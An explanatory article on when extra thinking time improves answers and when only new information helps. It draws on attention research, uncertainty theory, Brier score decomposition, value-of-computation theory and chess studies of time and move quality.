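# Returns to Extra Thinking Time When Real-World Information Is Missing

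## What does it mean for a problem to lack information rather than reasoning?

Extra thinking time greatly improves answers to some questions but hardly helps with others, largely because the questions are difficult for different reasons. A problem is reasoning-limited when a person or AI system already has enough facts, and better or longer thinking would improve the answer. It is information-limited when the reasoner already uses the available facts well and only new ones would help. Psychologists, statisticians and forecasting researchers have each worked out some version of this distinction, mostly under different names.

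Proving a theorem is limited almost entirely by reasoning. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a mathematician who has the axioms could in principle prove it without any further information, given enough time.

Suppose that on 10 January a political forecaster has to estimate the probability that a named minister will resign by the end of March. Alone in the same room with a stack of newspapers, the forecaster would probably make real progress on the first day and very little in the second week. The minister may not have decided yet, and an inquiry that could end the minister's career may not have reported. The forecaster can't reliably infer facts that don't exist yet from January's newspapers.

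### Effort that stops paying

The best-known form of this contrast comes from a 1975 paper on human attention by the psychologist Donald Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow. They called a task resource-limited when performance depends on how much processing goes into it, and data-limited when performance depends on the quality of the data instead. Their resources included processing effort and memory capacity. Thinking time can naturally be added, since an extra hour of thought is an extra hour of processing.

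*Course Handout* (Smith, 2003), a teaching summary of the theory, describes the theory's idealized curve of performance against resources. Below some minimum, effort achieves nothing. At the minimum, performance jumps to a base level, then climbs more and more slowly as resources grow, until the task becomes data-limited. Beyond that point, more effort does not improve performance.

The standard illustration is listening to speech in noise. A listener can often make out a poor recording by concentrating harder. But some recordings are so bad that no amount of effort helps, as Wingfield, Amichetti and Lash (2015) explain in *Cognitive aging and hearing acuity*. Mattys, O'Leary and colleagues have since built a new framework for speech perception on this idea in *Reconceptualizing cognitive listening*.

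One listening experiment comes close to a direct test of extra thinking time. Knight, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech-on-Speech Listening*, report that O'Leary and colleagues inserted silent pauses into rapid speech to give listeners more time to process the same words. The pauses improved recall when the speech was moderately degraded, but not when it was severely degraded.

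Knight and colleagues' own evidence supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Their 240 participants heard a man and a woman speak different sentences at once and transcribed one of the two. In the hardest condition, with nothing to separate the voices, participants scored 21%. Scores on memory and attention tests also predicted performance least in this condition, with a slope of 0.23, compared with 0.30 to 0.34 in the easier conditions. However, none of the differences between pairs of conditions were statistically significant, so the experiment suggests a data limit but does not establish one.

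A flat stretch in real measurements is weaker evidence of a data limit than the diagram makes it look. Norman and Bobrow's curve can level off partway up, where performance won't improve until the task gets another block of resources. Anyone who stopped measuring there would conclude too early that they had reached a data limit. Scores can also stop rising because the test can't register further improvement, as when a listener already gets every word right. Wingfield and colleagues mention this ceiling problem, which researchers were debating by 1976.

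Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, thought "data quality" too narrow a name for everything that fixes the height of the curve, which includes the performer's practice and the state of the performer's memory. Their example is a person counting roosters and hens in a barnyard, who can choose how much attention to pay but can't choose the light or how well he can tell a rooster from a hen. Similarly, in the minister question, a newcomer to politics may stop improving at a level that a veteran reaches in five minutes with the same newspapers, so one person's plateau is not necessarily the best the evidence allows.

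### Three ways to spend a month

Norman and Bobrow's curve holds the data fixed while effort varies. Outside the laboratory, both usually change together, and someone could spend a month on the minister question in three different ways.

Deliberation is reasoning only about evidence one already has. The forecaster might notice that three damaging newspaper stories all trace back to one leak, and so count as one piece of evidence. Or they might remember how many ministers in similar trouble stayed in office for the following three months, and realize that a first guess of 40% was far too high. Such corrections can change a forecast a lot, but the forecaster eventually has none left to make.

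Search means looking for evidence that exists but that the reasoner does not have. A committee transcript may show that the minister misled colleagues, or a journalist may know that the prime minister has already sounded out a replacement. Some existing evidence is still inaccessible to the forecaster, such as a resignation letter in a locked drawer.

Waiting means letting time pass, or running an experiment, so that new evidence becomes available. If the inquiry reports on 20 February, a forecast made on 21 February can use findings that nobody could have looked up in January. Waiting is the most powerful of the three here, but also the most self-defeating, because on 1 April anybody can answer the question without a forecast.

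The three interact. Hours of deliberation might convince the forecaster that the outcome depends on the inquiry, which tells the forecaster whom to telephone, but the gain in accuracy still comes from what that person says. An experimenter who gives forecasters several more weeks and an internet connection supplies all three at once. If forecasts made on 1 March are more accurate than those made on 10 January, the seven weeks of extra thought may have contributed nothing.

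### Irreducible by whom, and when?

Statisticians draw a related distinction between aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which no analysis or experiment can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) gives the usual example of a coin, where the outcome of a single toss is aleatory and doubt about whether the coin is fair is epistemic. For somebody betting on just one toss, the two merge into a single uncertainty about the outcome.

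Whether uncertainty counts as "aleatory" depends on when one asks, so the term does not simply mean "only waiting helps". In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) model a future event as the sum of all the signals that bear on it, past and future, and count the signals not yet available as aleatory uncertainty. On that view, uncertainty about the inquiry's verdict is aleatory in January and becomes epistemic on 20 February for anyone who has not yet read the report, although the verdict is as important as before.

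The label also depends on which evidence the reasoner considers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, warn against treating the two categories as absolute, because describing each case in more detail can turn one into the other. If a forecaster records only a minister's party and years in office, resignations will look like pure chance. Some of that apparent chance becomes predictable once the forecaster adds press coverage, past scandals and relations with the prime minister, but very few past cases will match on so many details.

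Machine-learning researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on how the data are collected as well as on the uncertainty itself. Young imagines a hidden fair coin and two places to collect observations. At place A, every observation is a random flip unrelated to the hidden coin. At place B, an observation shows the hidden coin exactly. Someone who must predict what B will show, but collects only from A, is as uncertain after a million observations as after none. A single observation from B would remove the uncertainty. Similarly, a thousand more newspaper profiles of the minister may not reduce the uncertainty, while one frank conversation with the prime minister's chief of staff may remove it.

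When useful observations are rare rather than absent, it matters how many observations one can collect. If one observation in 10,000 comes from B, a thousand observations have about a one-in-ten chance of including any that help. Young shows that the number required is inversely proportional to the share that are useful. A deadline can therefore leave too little time to reduce an uncertainty that is reducible in principle.

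The source of an uncertainty also doesn't determine whether anyone can reduce it. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan et al., 2023) gives the example of disagreement among the people who label data for language models. This disagreement looks like randomness in the data, but clearer instructions to the labelers can reduce it. Researchers also disagree about the error that remains when somebody learns from unlimited data with the wrong kind of model. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, some call that error irreducible because more data won't fix it, while others call it reducible because a better model would. The second view is more useful for valuing thinking time, because a reasoner can choose a better model without gathering new information.

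The term "irreducible uncertainty" is therefore usable only if its conditions are stated. It means the uncertainty that remains after ideal reasoning on all the evidence obtainable at the time of the decision.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually measure what extra time adds to a probability forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the forecaster gives the minister a 20% chance of resigning. If the minister stays, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If the minister goes, it is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Researchers average over many questions because a sensible 20% forecast will still score 0.64 one time in five. A forecaster minimizes the expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

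Published Brier scores use two different scales. Older forecasting-tournament papers often add up the squared errors for every possible outcome. The minister forecast then scores 0.04 for "resigns" plus 0.04 for "stays", or 0.08 in total, and the worst possible score is 2. Recent AI benchmarks generally use a scale from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no questions, halving a score on the older scale converts it to the newer one. Always answering 50% scores 0.5 on the older scale and 0.25 on the newer one, so a score of 0.25 can be good on the older scale but is worthless on the newer one.

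The Brier score improves with both calibration and refinement. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about a fifth of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% occur. Refinement is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. If one minister in ten resigns in a typical quarter, a forecaster who says 10% for every minister is perfectly calibrated but has no refinement.

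A game from Satopää and colleagues shows how these qualities relate to information. A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and players state the probability that both flips land heads. The expected scores below follow by arithmetic and use the 0 to 1 scale.

| What the player knows or believes | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The rules only | always 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| The rules, but wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance | always 0.36 | 0.1996 |
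| An unrelated toss, mistaken for the first one | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The real first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Both tosses | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The player who knows only the rules and the player who sees the real first toss are both calibrated. Their scores differ only because seeing the toss adds refinement. The player misled by the unrelated toss makes forecasts that vary just as much, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome, and forecasting researchers call it noise.

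Through deliberation, the misled player can realize that the toss is irrelevant, which lowers the expected score from 0.25 to 0.1875 and removes a quarter of the original error. That score is the error floor, the best expected score that perfect reasoning could reach on that evidence. If the first coin has already landed, the player can search for how it fell and lower the score to 0.125, removing another quarter of the original error. The remaining half can be removed only after the second coin lands.

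Few real problems sit at either extreme. Norman and Bobrow wrote that "most processes have both data-limited and resource-limited regions", and Knight and colleagues place most everyday tasks somewhere along a spectrum. The minister question belongs there too, but it has no game rules from which to work out how much of the error comes from missing information and how much from reasoning. Satopää and colleagues consider it arguably impossible even to tell noise from bias in forecasts of a single event, though forecasts of many events make an estimate possible. It is therefore usually better to ask how much each contributes to the error than to ask whether a problem lacks information or reasoning.

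## How much can thinking add in theory when no new evidence arrives?

In the coin game, the player misled by an unrelated toss could lower the expected score from 0.25 to 0.1875 by thinking, but no further. Every probability forecast has a similar limit, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

Let p be the probability that ideal reasoning would give an event on the evidence held, and let f be the forecast. With probability p the event happens, and the forecaster scores (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the forecaster scores f². The expected Brier score is therefore:

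p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f²

Adding and subtracting p² turns the right-hand side into:

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecast f affects only (f − p)², the squared gap between the forecast and the probability p that the evidence supports. Thinking longer can reduce that gap to zero, but it can't reduce the error floor, p(1 − p), which depends only on the evidence. The floor is highest, at 0.25, when the evidence puts an event at 50%, and it is zero when the evidence makes the outcome certain. A mathematician who gives a provable theorem a 50% chance of being true also has an expected score of 0.25, but the floor in that case is zero, so finding a proof would lower the expected score to zero.

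The algebra assumes that p exists. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) defines the matching quantity as the probability of an outcome given a set of recorded features. In a large population, that is the share of cases with those features in which the event happens. A single parliamentary vote has no such population, and two careful people may start from different base rates, so for one-off events p is an idealization that nobody can look up.

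### A forecast at 70%

Suppose a forecaster has some newspapers and must estimate the chance that parliament passes a certain bill by the end of June. A perfect reading of the newspapers supports 70%. The lowest expected squared error is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The forecaster is right on average but says 55% on some days and 85% on others, depending on which article they read last. If the two answers are equally common, each misses the true probability of 70% by 0.15, so the noise has a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225. This raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.2325.

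A forecaster can reduce this noise by making the forecast several times and averaging the results. If the errors in each attempt were independent, averaging n attempts would divide the noise variance by n, and the expected score would approach the floor as n grew. But someone who rethinks a question usually repeats some of the same errors, such as trusting one columnist too much. If half the variance is common to all the attempts, averaging reduces only the other half, and the expected score becomes 0.22125 + 0.01125/n.

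Suppose the forecaster can call someone who knows whether the second-largest party has decided to back the bill. There is a two-thirds chance that the answer is yes, which would raise p to 0.95, and a one-third chance that it is no, which would lower p to 0.2. The weighted average of the new values must still be 0.7, because a forecaster who expected the call to raise p on average should have raised it already. The floor is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 after a yes and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 after a no, which gives a weighted average of 0.085.

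| What the forecaster does | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Makes one noisy forecast | 0.2325 |
| Averages 2 attempts | 0.2269 |
| Averages 10 attempts | 0.2224 |
| Averages unlimited attempts | 0.2213 |
| Reasons perfectly from the newspapers | 0.21 |
| Makes the call, but stays as noisy as before | 0.1075 |
| Makes the call and reasons perfectly | 0.085 |

Averaging two attempts gives half the maximum possible gain from averaging. Perfect reasoning would gain 0.0225, while the telephone call lowers the floor by 0.125, more than five times as much. So even a noisy forecaster does far better by making the call than by reasoning perfectly without it.

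The figure of 0.125 is also the variance of the new probability around the old one: (2/3 × 0.25²) + (1/3 × 0.5²). Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use the law of total variance to show that, in general, extra information lowers the floor by exactly the variance of the probabilities it leads to. A fact that would barely move p, whatever it turned out to be, would therefore improve the score very little.

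The rule holds on average, but a particular fact can raise the floor. If the newspapers had supported 90% and the call then brought p down to 50%, the floor would rise from 0.09 to 0.25. The forecaster would still be better off for the call, because sticking to 90% would then give an expected score of 0.41.

Thinking has added little so far because this forecaster was nearly right to begin with. Suppose another forecaster says 40% because they believe the bill needs a two-thirds majority, when one of the newspapers plainly states that a simple majority will do. The error adds (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.09 to the expected score, bringing it to 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. Thinking can remove the whole 0.09 without any new facts. Averaging won't remove any of it if the forecaster makes the same mistake every time, so the extra time has to go into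 checking the premises.

How much thinking can add therefore depends on the forecaster as well as the question. Given the same bill and the same newspapers, thinking could add 0.09 for the person who misread the voting rule but only 0.0004 for an expert who says 68%.

A well-calibrated forecaster may still have more to gain from thinking. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe two equally common kinds of case, in which the event happens 90% and 10% of the time. Someone who says 50% for every case is calibrated but scores 0.25, while the lowest average score for a forecaster who can tell the cases apart is 0.09. Recalibration can't close this gap of 0.16, because it replaces each stated probability with the frequency that went with it in the past, and 50% is already the right frequency for a forecast of 50%. The forecaster has to go back to the features of the cases and use them to tell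 the two kinds apart. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) credits Murphy and Winkler with essentially this observation in 1977.

### Paying for facts and paying for thoughts

The Brier score penalizes every error, including errors that don't affect what anyone does. Decision theorists instead put the question in terms of money or utility. In his 1966 information value theory, Ronald Howard asked how much a decision-maker should pay for a piece of information before choosing.

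Suppose a bookmaker charges £60 for a ticket that pays £100 if the bill passes. If the chance of passage is 70%, buying the ticket has an expected profit of £10. Someone who first learns the party's decision will buy if the chance rises to 95%, with an expected profit of £35, and will decline if it falls to 20%, making nothing. The average profit is then £23.33, so learning the decision is worth £13.33. Someone who knew the result of the vote would buy only winning tickets and make £40 in 70% of cases, or £28 on average. Knowing the result is therefore worth £18 to this buyer, and no other information about the vote can be worth more.

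In *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, Matheson (1968) applied the same method to thinking. He valued four ways of studying a bidding problem before placing the bid: clairvoyance, complete analysis, Monte Carlo analysis (estimating by random simulation) and numerical analysis. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) reports that the British statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search in 1968. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) distinguishes the value of external information from the value of internal information, which comes from thinking.

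Thinking, like new evidence, has value for a decision only if it might change that decision, so its value can differ from the improvement in Brier score. In the ticket example, the forecaster who misread the voting rule declines the ticket at 40% and forgoes an expected £10, so rereading the newspapers is worth £10. The noisy forecaster declines half the time, whenever the answer comes out at 55%, and would gain an expected £5 from steadier reasoning. A third forecaster says 90%. Correcting that to 70% would improve the expected Brier score by 0.04 but would be worth nothing for this decision, because this forecaster buys the ticket either way.

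Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't have negative expected value for someone who reasons coherently. Someone who looks at the evidence first can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so looking can only add options. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched another in an unpublished note.

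Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the theorem's assumptions. Gathering the evidence must not spoil the thing being tested, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The reasoner must also be certain that they will update properly on the evidence and then choose the best act.

Skyrms then extends the proof to cases with no outside evidence, where somebody just thinks about a subject and hopes for an insight. The proof requires the thinker to trust the process. If they suppose that an evening's thought will leave them 80% confident in a claim, they must now regard 80% as the right probability for it, given that supposition. Someone who knows that late-night brooding always leads them to expect the worst fails this condition, and for them extra thinking may well have negative value. Even when the condition holds, the theorem concerns only what the thinker expects and doesn't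 guarantee that thinking will actually help.

### When to stop

Thinking uses time that could go to something else. In work published between 1988 and 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of reasoning as an action with a penalty, and the choice of steps as a decision problem. They called the study of this problem rational metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the penalties for all that computing. The reasoner should therefore stop and act when no available computation has a positive value.

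The rule is only as good as people's beliefs about their own thinking, and those who would gain most from further thought may be the least likely to see a reason for it. The person who says 40% because of the voting rule doesn't know that they have misread anything. Suppose they allow a one-in-ten chance that rereading the newspapers will take them to 70%, and expect to end up slightly below 40% otherwise. Rereading then looks worth a tenth of £10, or £1. If it would cost £2 of their time, they should stop under the rule, although somebody who could see the mistake would tell them to carry on.

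Looking only one step ahead can also make a forecaster stop too soon. Suppose the forecaster has made two separate mistakes, and correcting each would add 15 points. Correcting one raises the forecast from 40% to 55%, which is still too low to justify a £60 ticket, so each correction looks worthless by itself. Correcting both raises it to 70% and changes the decision. Hay and colleagues note that one-step rules tend to stop too soon because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that whenever a one-step rule calls for another computation, the best possible rule does too.

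Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. For the ticket buyer at 70%, the limit is £18 divided by £2, or an average of nine computations. This limit is loose for thinking without new evidence, because no amount of thinking about newspapers can provide the clairvoyant's perfect information.

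A single bout of thinking can still last much longer than average. In one of their examples, a reasoner chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds. Each simulated success of the uncertain option doubles the odds that its rate is two-thirds, and each simulated failure halves them. A success followed by a failure therefore returns the reasoner to the starting odds, with the same reason to continue. If each simulation takes little enough time, the best policy can keep simulating for any length of time, although long runs are very unlikely.

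If the uncertain option's success rate could instead be anything from 0 to 100%, all equally likely at first, each simulation moves the estimate less than the one before. Hay and colleagues prove that there is then a maximum number of simulations the best policy will run. If each simulation reduces the final reward by 1% of the value of a success, that maximum is no more than 22.

Nobody can follow the stopping rule exactly, because doing so requires working out the best sequence of thoughts. Sezener cites a proof that, for a general class of problems, this is harder than the original reasoning. With a good reasoner, managing thinking perfectly would often take more computation than it saved. Sezener thinks some metareasoning can work better than either perfect metareasoning or none, and Hay and colleagues found that approximate rules for choosing simulations improved a Go-playing program.

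### Consequences nobody has drawn

The analysis so far assumes that a reasoner who has the evidence also knows what follows from it. Suppose that six newspapers each report how a different party will vote. Together the votes are enough to pass the bill, but nobody has added them up. In the algebra, the sum is already part of the evidence, so p is close to 1 and the floor is close to zero, even though a forecaster learns the total only by doing the addition.

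In classical information theory, thinking cannot add information about the world when no new evidence arrives. The data processing inequality states that no operation on a set of data can increase the information the data carry about something else. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, states that "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

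Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, object that the inequality describes an observer with unlimited computing power. For example, encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans in the classical sense, because enough computation would decrypt them, but almost none for a human reader. They therefore measure information by how well a limited class of predictors can use it, and on that measure decryption creates information.

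Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, develop the point with cases in which computation produces nearly everything of interest. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms. The program AlphaZero, given only the rules of board games, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Whether something looks random also depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator is completely predictable to anyone who has its starting key, but an observer without the key and with realistic computing power can't distinguish it from chance.

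The error-floor identity still holds, but some of the error it classes as recoverable by thought may be out of reach in practice. Suppose someone must say whether an encrypted message orders an attack, and they can't break the cipher. They will answer about 50% and expect to score 0.25. The floor is zero because ideal reasoning would decrypt the message, so under the identity the entire error is recoverable by thought. In practice they may recover none of it in a month of thinking, but with a stolen key they would recover all of it in a minute. Facts and computation can substitute for each other here, and the lowest score a real reasoner can reach depends on computing power as well as evidence.

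Some problems fall between the sum and the cipher, and computation recovers part of the answer. Finzi and colleagues mention chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the exact state far ahead. A limited observer can still learn how often the system visits each kind of state. By analogy, a forecaster may go from having no idea whether it will rain on a date months away to a sound estimate of 30%, and then improve no further.

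The best reason to expect a lot from extra thinking is that people often haven't worked out everything that follows from the evidence they already have. This argument applies only when the answer follows from that evidence, as it does for the six newspapers and the encrypted message. It doesn't apply to a vote that depends on a member of parliament who is still undecided.

The identity also gives the value of thinking about which fact to look for. Suppose the forecaster has time for only one telephone call. Asking about the second-largest party lowers the expected score by 0.125. Asking a lobbyist, whose answer would move p only to 0.75 or 0.65, lowers it by 0.0025. Choosing the better call therefore lowers the expected score by an extra 0.1225, over five times as much as removing all the noise from the original forecast.

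The best item to inspect can change from one decision to the next, and it isn't always the most uncertain one. Hay and colleagues describe a choice among three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with even odds in each case, while the third has a known value. Inspecting either uncertain option reveals its true value but subtracts 0.2 from the chooser's total. If the known option is worth 0, the first option is worth inspecting. There is little point in starting with the second, because even at 0.25 it would still beat the known option. If the known option is worth 1 instead, the chooser should inspect the second option first, because a result of 0.25 would now make the known option better, even though the uncertain options are unchanged.

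## How much does extra time help in chess, and in games with hidden cards?

In chess, both players see the whole board and the rules determine the result of perfect play, so enough thinking could in principle eliminate every error. But the possible continuations multiply too fast for anyone to follow them all. This makes chess a good place to measure the returns to reasoning alone.

Poker players can't see their opponents' cards or the cards still to come, but they know what is in the deck. The game therefore shows how much thinking can help when facts are missing but the odds are known.

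### What another doubling is worth to a chess engine

A chess engine is a program that searches through possible moves and replies and scores the resulting positions. Testers can measure the value of extra thinking time by playing an engine against a copy that has twice as much time. They convert the results into Elo ratings, where a lead of d points means an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win.

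The first doublings of thinking time make a chess engine much stronger. In tests of the engine Komodo 9.3 on a single processor core, the first doubling gained 144 rating points and the second another 133, according to *Doubling of time control*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess. A lead of 144 points means scoring about 70% against the version with less time.

Later engines, which play better to begin with, gain less. Self-play matches with time allowances of one to sixteen seconds gave these results:

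| Change in time | Elo gain, Stockfish 14 | Elo gain, Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | 37 | 55 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 35 | 47 |
| 4 to 8 seconds | 15 | 44 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | 27 | 34 |

Stockfish's rise from 15 back to 27 could easily be chance, but Komodo's gains shrink with each doubling. The last doubling added 34 points, enough to score about 55%, and took eight extra seconds, compared with one for the first.

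In another TalkChess discussion, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most*, Blass recalls that doubling an engine's speed used to add about 70 points and says that top engines now gain almost nothing from it. He gives no measurements for the second claim, which probably holds only at fairly long time controls. When the gain drops below 70 points also depends on the engine. In amateur experiments, this happened at around one million positions per move for Stockfish 8 and around four million for the older Houdini 3.

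The decline occurs partly because engines search one layer deeper at a time, and each new layer takes longer than the last. According to a reply in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most*, an engine therefore gets fewer and fewer chances per second to change its choice. An engine that already plays nearly perfectly also has few better moves left to find.

Draws are the other reason, partly because they shrink the measured Elo lead even when the ratio of wins to losses stays the same. Suppose the engine with more time wins twice as many games as it loses. If it wins 60%, loses 30% and draws 10%, it scores 65%, a lead of 108 Elo points. If it wins 10%, loses 5% and draws 85%, it scores 52.5%, a lead of only 17 points. A contributor to *Doubling of time control* saw this as a flaw in the Elo model, because an engine given an hour will choose much better moves than one given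 a second, even if careful play on both sides produces more draws.

The same effect complicates comparisons between rating lists. One list put Stockfish 17.1 at almost 3800 in blitz (very fast games), and another put it at 3600 in rapid. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, explains that the ratings come from separate pools of opponents and that fast games reveal differences between engines more clearly. The lower rapid rating therefore doesn't mean that the engine plays worse with more time.

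So a small Elo gain can mean that extra search hardly improves the moves, or that it improves them in games that both sides would have drawn anyway. Blass suspects that doubling the thinking time would help more in a version of chess without draws. In *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos guessed that Komodo's gains would vanish at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, where every game against itself would end in a draw. He later withdrew some of his more general claims about how draws, ratings and diminishing returns are related.

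Better software and more training can both replace thinking time. According to Stockfish's developers, version 17 analyzes games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality, which is equivalent to about 2.6 doublings of thinking time. In experiments with the board game Hex, using ten times more computation in training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. How much a player gains from an extra minute therefore depends on how well it already plays after the first minute.

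### Grandmasters with less time

Human players are much further from perfect play than engines, so they should gain more from extra time. Most of the evidence supports this.

Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, studied 20 grandmasters who played in both a standard and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 or 1999. They compared 104 pairs of games between the same opponents. Players had an average of three minutes per move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in the blitz games.

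Fritz 9, a chess program, found a better alternative to 20% of moves in standard games and 27% in blitz, and the average mistake grew from 0.98 to 1.45 pawns. The expected loss per move, which combines how often players erred with how badly, rose from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns. Eighteen of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

When these grandmasters had one twenty-fourth of the standard time, Fritz couldn't improve on 73% of their moves, compared with 80% in standard games. Most of what they knew about a position evidently came to them within seconds. The extra minutes in standard games prevented a fairly small number of mistakes, but one mistake can lose a game.

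Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst had found much the same in 2003 with a smaller difference in thinking time. According to Vidulich and Tsang, grandmasters rated between 2530 and 2790 made more and larger blunders in rapid games, at about a minute per move, than in standard games.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan has measured such losses in Elo rating points by comparing players' moves with those of strong chess engines. His *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) gives preliminary estimates for two kinds of rapid chess. With 25 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move, about a quarter of the standard time, quality of play fell by 200 to 210 points. With 15 minutes plus 10 seconds, it fell by 280 to 290.

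A cut to one quarter is two halvings, so each halving took away about 100 points. Regan also thinks it plausible that a cut of 25–30% from standard time would lose only about 30 points. Going from 25 minutes to 15, with the same 10 seconds per move, is a similar cut over a 60-move game, and it appears to lose about 80 points. The comparison is rough because the players in the two kinds of event differed, but it fits the diminishing returns seen in engines.

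The world champion Magnus Carlsen may be an exception. Regan rated his play in the rapid tiebreak of the 2018 title match at 2945, higher than his standard rating. But the estimate came from only three games and had a margin of error of 190 points. Regan accepts that a collapsing opponent can make the winner's moves look better than they were.

Some psychologists have concluded that expertise in chess rests mainly on fast recognition. Bruce Burns found that players' rankings in blitz tournaments accounted for 64–81% of the variation in their rankings by standard rating. But rankings only compare players with each other, so they would stay the same even if every player played much worse in blitz, say by 200 rating points.

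In a laboratory study, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave chess players five minutes on each position and asked them to think aloud. Both stronger and weaker players chose better moves than the first ones they mentioned, and the improvement was greatest in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions but 22% in difficult ones. Each comparison is between the same player's first and final moves in the same position, so differences in difficulty can't explain the improvement.

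### Why the faster moves look better

A much larger dataset seems to contradict all this. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analyzed more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 professional games and found that players were less likely to choose the best move when they thought for longer.

Every player had a rating of at least 2500. The researchers left out each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often play from memory. For every later position, Stockfish 17 searched 22 moves deep, and the researchers recorded whether the player had made the move it recommended.

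They compared each player's moves only with that player's other moves in the same game, so the result can't come from weak players being slow. They also controlled for:

- the move number and which side was ahead
- the time left on the player's clock
- the number of positions Stockfish had to examine, as a measure of complexity
- the gap between the best move and the second best

With these controls, each extra minute in classical chess was associated with a drop of 1.8 percentage points in the chance of playing the best move. The drop was 10.8 points per minute in rapid and 55 in blitz, or about 0.9 points per second in blitz, where players seldom have a minute to spend. When the researchers instead sorted the moves in each format into ten groups from fastest to slowest, the decline was about equally steep in all three formats.

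*Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from Sunde's university, LMU Munich, quotes him as saying that "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions" if the measured difficulty stays the same. The data don't support taking this as advice to move faster.

The trouble is that players choose how long to think. They move quickly when they see the answer and slowly when they don't. Suppose that a player meets equal numbers of easy and hard positions, with these chances of finding the best move:

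| Position | After 1 minute | After 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 82% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% |

Extra thinking time helps in both easy and hard positions, but slow moves can still succeed less often than fast ones because players spend longer on hard positions. For example, a player who faces equal numbers of each might spend one minute on easy positions and succeed in 80% of them, and spend five minutes on hard positions and succeed in 40%. Each extra minute would appear to lower the success rate by 10 points. But limiting the player to one minute per move would lower the overall success rate from 60% to 50%.

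Sunde and colleagues' controls can't fully solve this problem because they can't capture everything that makes a position hard for a particular player at a particular moment. A position that takes an engine a long search may contain a pattern the player has known since childhood, while a simple-looking one may include a quiet retreat that people tend to miss. The association remained when the researchers used measures based on Maia, an engine trained to imitate human moves, but their version imitates a player rated 1900, far below anybody in the sample.

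The paper's interpretation is more cautious than the press release's. Sunde and colleagues interpret long thinking times as a sign of difficulty that their measures miss. In the model they favor, thinking longer gives a player more information and so tends to improve the choice. Two kinds of selection work against this, because players stop early when the signals in favor of a move are strong and when they happen to understand the position quickly. The data show only the combined effect of longer thought and this selection.

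Their estimates for time left on the clock also suggest that more time helps. Among classical moves that took equally long, having an extra 10 minutes left was associated with a 0.8-percentage-point higher chance of playing the best move. In an earlier version of the study, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), having more time left was associated with worse moves until the researchers accounted for the time spent on each move, and then with better ones. This reversal makes the estimate hard to interpret as a simple effect of time.

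Deadlines provide a better test because they force players to hurry over moves they would rather think about. Vidulich and Tsang also studied 11 world championship matches in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. From move 21 onwards, moves that took under a minute generally lost less than slower ones, as Sunde and colleagues would predict. But from move 36 to move 40, when players were running out of time, the fast moves were worse. At move 41 the players received another hour, they slowed down, and the average loss per move fell sharply.

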